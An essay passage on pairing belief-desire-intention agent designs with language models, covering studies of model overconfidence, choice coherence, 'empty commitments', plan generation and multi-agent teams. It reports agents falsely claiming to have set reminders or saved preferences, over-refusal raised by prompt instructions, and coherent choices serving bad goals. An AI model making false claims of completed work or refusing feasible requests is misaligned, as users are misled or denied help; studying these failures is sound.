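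Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD) is a theory built from interviews with 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States, most of them software developers. According to BARD, teams repeatedly scope the need, build an agent, observe its behaviour and revise what they are asking for, rather than settling the requirements at the start. The requirement gradually turns from a fixed specification into a set of criteria for judging behaviour. For instance, the router's owner might see it send one customer's three parcels with three different carriers, and only then realise that customers want a single delivery.

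The account is believable, and six of the interviewees confirmed it when the researchers went back to them. But interviews about how teams work cannot show that working this way produces better agents than writing more down beforehand. Wooldridge and Jennings already warned in 1999 that experimenting tempted agent developers to skip requirements. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements received the least attention of any stage of development.

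Researchers from the older tradition worry that newcomers will waste effort on problems that the older researchers solved long ago. Bădică and colleagues give the example of storing new facts, which a traditional knowledge-based system can do and then reason from them. If someone tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, this affects only the current conversation, and the next user gets the old answer. If B reports a flooded depot, the router needs a record that outlasts the conversation, which a store of beliefs provides.

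Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, argues that the BDI model's rules for keeping and revising intentions can supply the control structure around a language model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) explains how. The language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide whether to adopt them. A filter checks each proposed goal before it becomes an intention, for example by asking a person to approve it. A monitor checks whether circumstances still suit the intention, and a reconsideration policy sets how often the agent replans, the choice that separated the bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld.

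The best argument for this structure is that code can enforce a rule whatever the model returns, while a prompt only makes the model more likely to follow it. Once a team knows that the router must never book a cancelled order, code is the better place for that rule. How much more structure the router needs depends on how well language models make choices and keep to a plan without it.

### Good choices from bad estimates

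In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of paid programming jobs. A model could decline any job, but if it accepted, it earned a dollar for completing the job and lost a dollar for failing. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. The researchers selected the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. Accepting or declining every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. Each model went through about 500 sequences of nine offers.

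All the models were overconfident. Suppose a model puts its chance at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.5:

| | Chance of success | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 60 cents |
| The truth | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |

Accepting is rational given the estimate, but it is actually worthless. Barkan and colleagues found throughout that the models' decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates, but that the estimates were too high. The old router had the same problem when a bug kept its estimate for carrier B at 0.6. Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards a model with wrong estimates has to predict its behaviour from those estimates instead of from the facts. The consistency test was fairly lenient, because the researchers worked out each model's utility function from its decisions, so a timid model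 and a reckless one could both count as rational.

Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs. It had hardly improved at telling which jobs it could do, but its profits rose because it turned down the ones it was least sure of. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. On longer software tasks, which allowed up to 70 tool calls, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

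These models date from 2025 or earlier. Later ones may estimate their own chances of success more accurately, though only the Claude family improved steadily from one model to the next. Engineers can already have the surrounding code record how often the agent succeeds at each kind of job and use those frequencies instead of the model's estimate, as the old router did for its carriers.

### Do the choices fit together?

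Other researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, whatever they earn. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used four axioms from the 1940s. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers carrier A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
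- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of some third outcome instead.

Models that reasoned at length before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that there is no sound basis for using the non-reasoning models in economic settings, because they often break even these basic rules.

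They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, more closely. It chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as 5 dollars for sure or a 10% chance of 100 dollars, which is worth 10 dollars on average. The model switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. But when the prompt asked it to act out mild fear, it never gambled. Emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only slightly, so they mostly changed its preferences rather than making them inconsistent. If a router's owner added a few anxious lines about late parcels to its prompt, the router could start booking the expensive carrier every time while still mostly complying with the axioms.

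The same model strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to a gamble with unknown odds, even when both had the same expected value. A router with that preference might never try a new carrier.

In a third experiment, reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs both by asking the models and by examining their internal activity. The models often had the relevant information about their position and the value of each move, but their moves reflected it less reliably. In the job experiment, a model made one decision alongside an estimate, whereas in the grid it had to turn many beliefs into a long series of moves. Okcu and colleagues do not claim to know what causes each failure, but their result means that an engineer cannot assume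 an agent will act on a fact just because it answers correctly when asked about it.

Broader scores are harder to use. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a high overall level of rationality, especially in larger models. But its benchmark includes questionnaires that psychologists use to measure how much people enjoy thinking, and a model's answers to those are weak evidence of which carrier it will book.

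### Coherent choices can serve bad aims

The axioms do not rule out any particular aim. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains this through representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective would account for it. The theorems do not require that objective to be a good one.

The simplest theorem is that an agent betting at prices it considers fair is safe from guaranteed losses if and only if its estimates obey the laws of probability. Suppose the router puts the chance that B delivers on time at 0.6 and the chance that B delivers late at 0.5. By those estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if B is on time, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays a dollar if B is late. If the router buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back exactly one dollar, so it loses 10 cents whatever B does. An engineer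 can therefore test a model's estimates without knowing how any delivery turned out, and Andrews proposes using the size of the guaranteed loss as a penalty in training.

If the router changes its second estimate to 0.4, it passes, even if B is really on time only one day in ten. A router that always picked the carrier most likely to lose the parcel could also satisfy every axiom of expected utility, because its choices would fit a utility function that rewards lost parcels. Andrews cites earlier research in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms and sometimes showed unappealing goals.

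This matters more for language models than it did for older agents. When an engineer wrote the utilities into the program, a reviewer could read them and object. With a language model, the engineer has to infer the utilities from the model's choices, and any finite set of choices fits many utility functions. If the router scores well on coherence, that rules out one kind of fault, but its owner still has to check by other means whether it is pursuing the right goals.

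### Promises that nothing can keep

A BDI program stores its intentions, but a language-model agent's intention may be only a sentence it has written. A chatbot that replies "I will remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user writes, so it won't send the reminder.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment. They define it as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and handing control back. Whether a promise is empty depends on how the developer has set up the agent, so a checker can find out at once, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps its word. The study covers several related failures:

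| Failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "I'll email you the summary" | A tool for sending email |
| Timing | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | Any way to run tomorrow |
| Someone else's action | "A colleague will call you back" | Any way to pass the request on |
| False claim | "Reminder set" | The reminder |
| Promise without a tool call | "I'll remind you at nine" | The call to a scheduler that the agent does have |

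The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, for example a request to remind someone about the rent. They gave these to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) in five set-ups. In the versions below, the prompt described a general assistant and gave no information about whether the agent would run again.

| What the agent had | Responses that failed |
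|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, Ministral 3 had the highest failure rate, at 60% of responses, and Qwen3.5 had the lowest, at 35%. When a lasting memory was available, agents falsely claimed to have saved a preference in about one response in ten.

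Without tools, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses and mostly explained that it could not do what the user asked. With a scheduler, it set up the action in about a third of responses. In most of another third, it first asked a question, such as what time the user wanted. It almost never made a promise without making the necessary call. Tang and colleagues report its results separately because it also labelled all the models' responses, including its own.

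The exact rates depend on that labelling. Two people checked a sample of 400 labels and found that the automatic checker had raised more false alarms than it had missed failures. Discounting every disputed case still leaves at least 31.5% of responses failing without tools, down from 45.9%. The researchers also wrote just over half the requests from templates. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, 26.2% of responses failed. The failure rate is therefore lower than the headline figure, but failures are still common in the cheap models that many deployments use.

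They tried three remedies. The first adds a few facts about the environment to the prompt, for example that the agent cannot act between messages. The second adds instructions, such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and asks the model to rewrite it if it fails. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal means declining a request that the agent could have carried out.

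| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the environment | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Facts helped when the agent had no way to act, because it then refused honestly instead of making a promise. They did not lead models to use a scheduler they already had. Checking and rewriting replies worked best, but it required an extra checking step for every reply. It also corrects only the wording, so the user learns that there is no reminder but still doesn't get one.

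A BDI program would treat the promise as a proposed intention. Before the user saw the reply, the program would check whether a plan exists for the intention and either store or reject it. Tang and colleagues did not test this, but their checker already identifies the promised action and the kind of tool it needs, so the surrounding code would mainly have to fill in the details and call the tool.

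An agent can store an intention and still mishandle it later. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a record that lists, for each intention, the event or time that should trigger it and whether it is pending, done or cancelled. Even with this record, the agent can miss the trigger, act when nothing is due, or act on an intention after the user has cancelled or rescheduled it. Code can use the record to block some of these failures, but a strict rule also blocks good actions. One version blocked every timed intention unless the agent had read the clock, even when the agent had guessed the time correctly.

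### A BDI program that calls a language model

Developers have combined the two kinds of agent starting from either one. Some start with a BDI program and use a language model to fill gaps in its plan library. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, modifies an AgentSpeak interpreter so that a goal with no matching plan doesn't fail immediately. Instead, the program sends the model a description of its goals, beliefs and available actions, and prompts it for new plans. It adds these to its library and tries the goal again. A new plan may introduce new subgoals but may use only actions that the program already has. A router built this way could obtain a plan for hiring a courier if it had an action for making telephone calls.

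In one experiment, an agent had to reach an object called "home" on a grid with obstacles and started with no plans. Four language models each had five attempts at generating plans for it. GPT-4.1 produced working plans every time, Claude 3.7 three times, DeepSeek V3 twice and Gemini 2.5 Pro once. Generated plans can therefore work, but twenty runs on one small task are weak evidence of how often they would work in a warehouse, and all four models are from 2025 or earlier.

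The approach has drawbacks. A reply from the language model may take many seconds, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan while the agent carries on with others. Programmers also have to describe in plain English what each goal, belief and action means, because the names alone don't give the language model enough information. Adding plans at run time also complicates verification. Even if a model checker has explored every run of the original library, it has not examined plans added later, so an engineer would need to check each new plan before use or enforce the important rules outside the plans.

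A language model can also make individual decisions inside a BDI program, sometimes badly. Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026), in *astra-langchain4j*, connected language models to ASTRA, a relative of AgentSpeak, and had them play noughts and crosses against an opponent that always took the first free square. GPT-4o mini lost consistently, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better. An improved program, which first asked the model whether it was in a losing position, won consistently for a while but started losing again on a later day, although nobody had changed the program. Both models are old, and current ones are far stronger. The game was still a poor use for language models, since a short conventional program can play it perfectly.

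### A language model inside a BDI loop

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) argue in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that language models contradict themselves, forget commitments and accumulate errors on long tasks. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and nothing catches mistakes, a 30-step task succeeds only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Their program therefore puts the model through a fixed cycle. It extracts beliefs and a goal from the question, turns the goal into an intention with a condition for success, finds or writes a plan, carries out the steps and checks each result.

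They tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that need web searches, files and calculation. The program answered 5 questions correctly (9.4%), and 7 when given three attempts at each. Starting with 52 plans saved from an earlier run did not raise the score. They did not run the same model without the BDI cycle or report running costs, so the experiment cannot show whether the structure helped. Bounded optimality would require that comparison between two programs on the same machine. They blame the low scores mainly on unreliable web searches and on the agent's habit of searching the web for information that was in a local file.

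One question does show what a stored plan can contribute. The agent had to work out how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. Without a saved plan, it looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and gave an absurd answer. With one, it looked up the right quantities and calculated 16.95, but was marked wrong because the expected answer was 17. About nine in ten checks would miss an error like the first one, because they only tested whether the program had stored a value under the expected name.

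Better evidence for structure comes from programs that use less of the BDI model. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) compares agents whose behaviour follows explicit programs with agents in which the same language model directs the work. The two kinds of agent had statistically indistinguishable success rates on four sets of tasks, including GAIA. The explicit programs did better on two others, a set of mathematical problems and a simulated telecoms help desk, and took less time and money there. But those programs need no beliefs or intentions in Rao and Georgeff's sense, so the result supports explicit control in general rather than the BDI model in particular.

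Some evidence also supports giving agents an explicit store of beliefs. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and changes only the information it can request. Agents performed better and more efficiently when they could ask about the current state of the world and simulate the effects of an action. *LAMB* (2026) replaces the growing record of past steps with a compact set of hypotheses about the world. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the benchmarks, beat larger models that reread their whole history. On one set of household tasks, it also read 98.65% less text than the untrained version of the same model with the full history. However, LAMB's beliefs are patterns of numbers inside the network, so an engineer cannot inspect them to find a false one. Being able to find false beliefs was McCarthy's main practical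 reason for describing programs by their beliefs.

### Several agents or one

Many developers also divide a job among several language-model agents. Ge and colleagues describe Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information in parallel and combines their findings. Searching suits a team because one search seldom depends on another. If each agent has a 60% chance of finding a certain fact and their failures are independent, there is a 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% chance that at least one of three agents finds it. The lead agent must still recognise the right answer. The real gain is smaller because three copies of one model given the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes, and the team uses about three times the computing.

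A chain of agents does not have this advantage. Collier and colleagues built a travel planner in which one agent drafts a trip, a second adds local activities, a third advises on language and a fourth writes the final version. All four used the same model and worked in a fixed order, each receiving what the earlier ones had written. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the chain succeeds 66% of the time, the same as a single agent doing all four steps. A chain does better only if later agents catch earlier mistakes.

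Language models have trouble catching an agent's mistakes when the reviewer uses the same model as the agent, because both have the same blind spots. In the noughts-and-crosses experiment, a second prompt asked the model to judge each proposed move and, if it was bad, to choose again. The agent played no better with this reviewer than without it. The reviewer sometimes rejected a move that would have blocked the opponent from winning, and at times it rejected every available square.

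Teams also bring back problems that the older researchers knew well. Alenezi names miscommunication, deadlock and collusion as open research problems. The two warehouse agents that each held something the other needed would deadlock just as easily if language models ran them. Fixed message formats limited how older agents could misunderstand one another. Bădică and colleagues point out that messages in ordinary language are flexible but ambiguous. An agent told to "send it with the usual carrier" may choose a different carrier from the one the sender meant. Agents with different owners must also bargain, and language models have lost much of a deal's value through delay when bargaining.

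Faults in a team of agents are also hard to locate. When users complained that Claude Research missed easily available information, its developers at Anthropic could not tell whether the queries, the choice of sources or the tools caused the problem until they began recording what the agents did. Updating the system was also difficult because some agents were always partway through a job. The developers ran the old and new versions side by side and moved the work across gradually.

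None of these cases compares a team with a single agent that has the same model, tools and amount of computation, so a team may do better simply because it uses more computation. Anthropic's guide for developers, as Ge and colleagues summarise it, recommends first testing whether a single call to a model can do the job, and adding coordination only when it can't.
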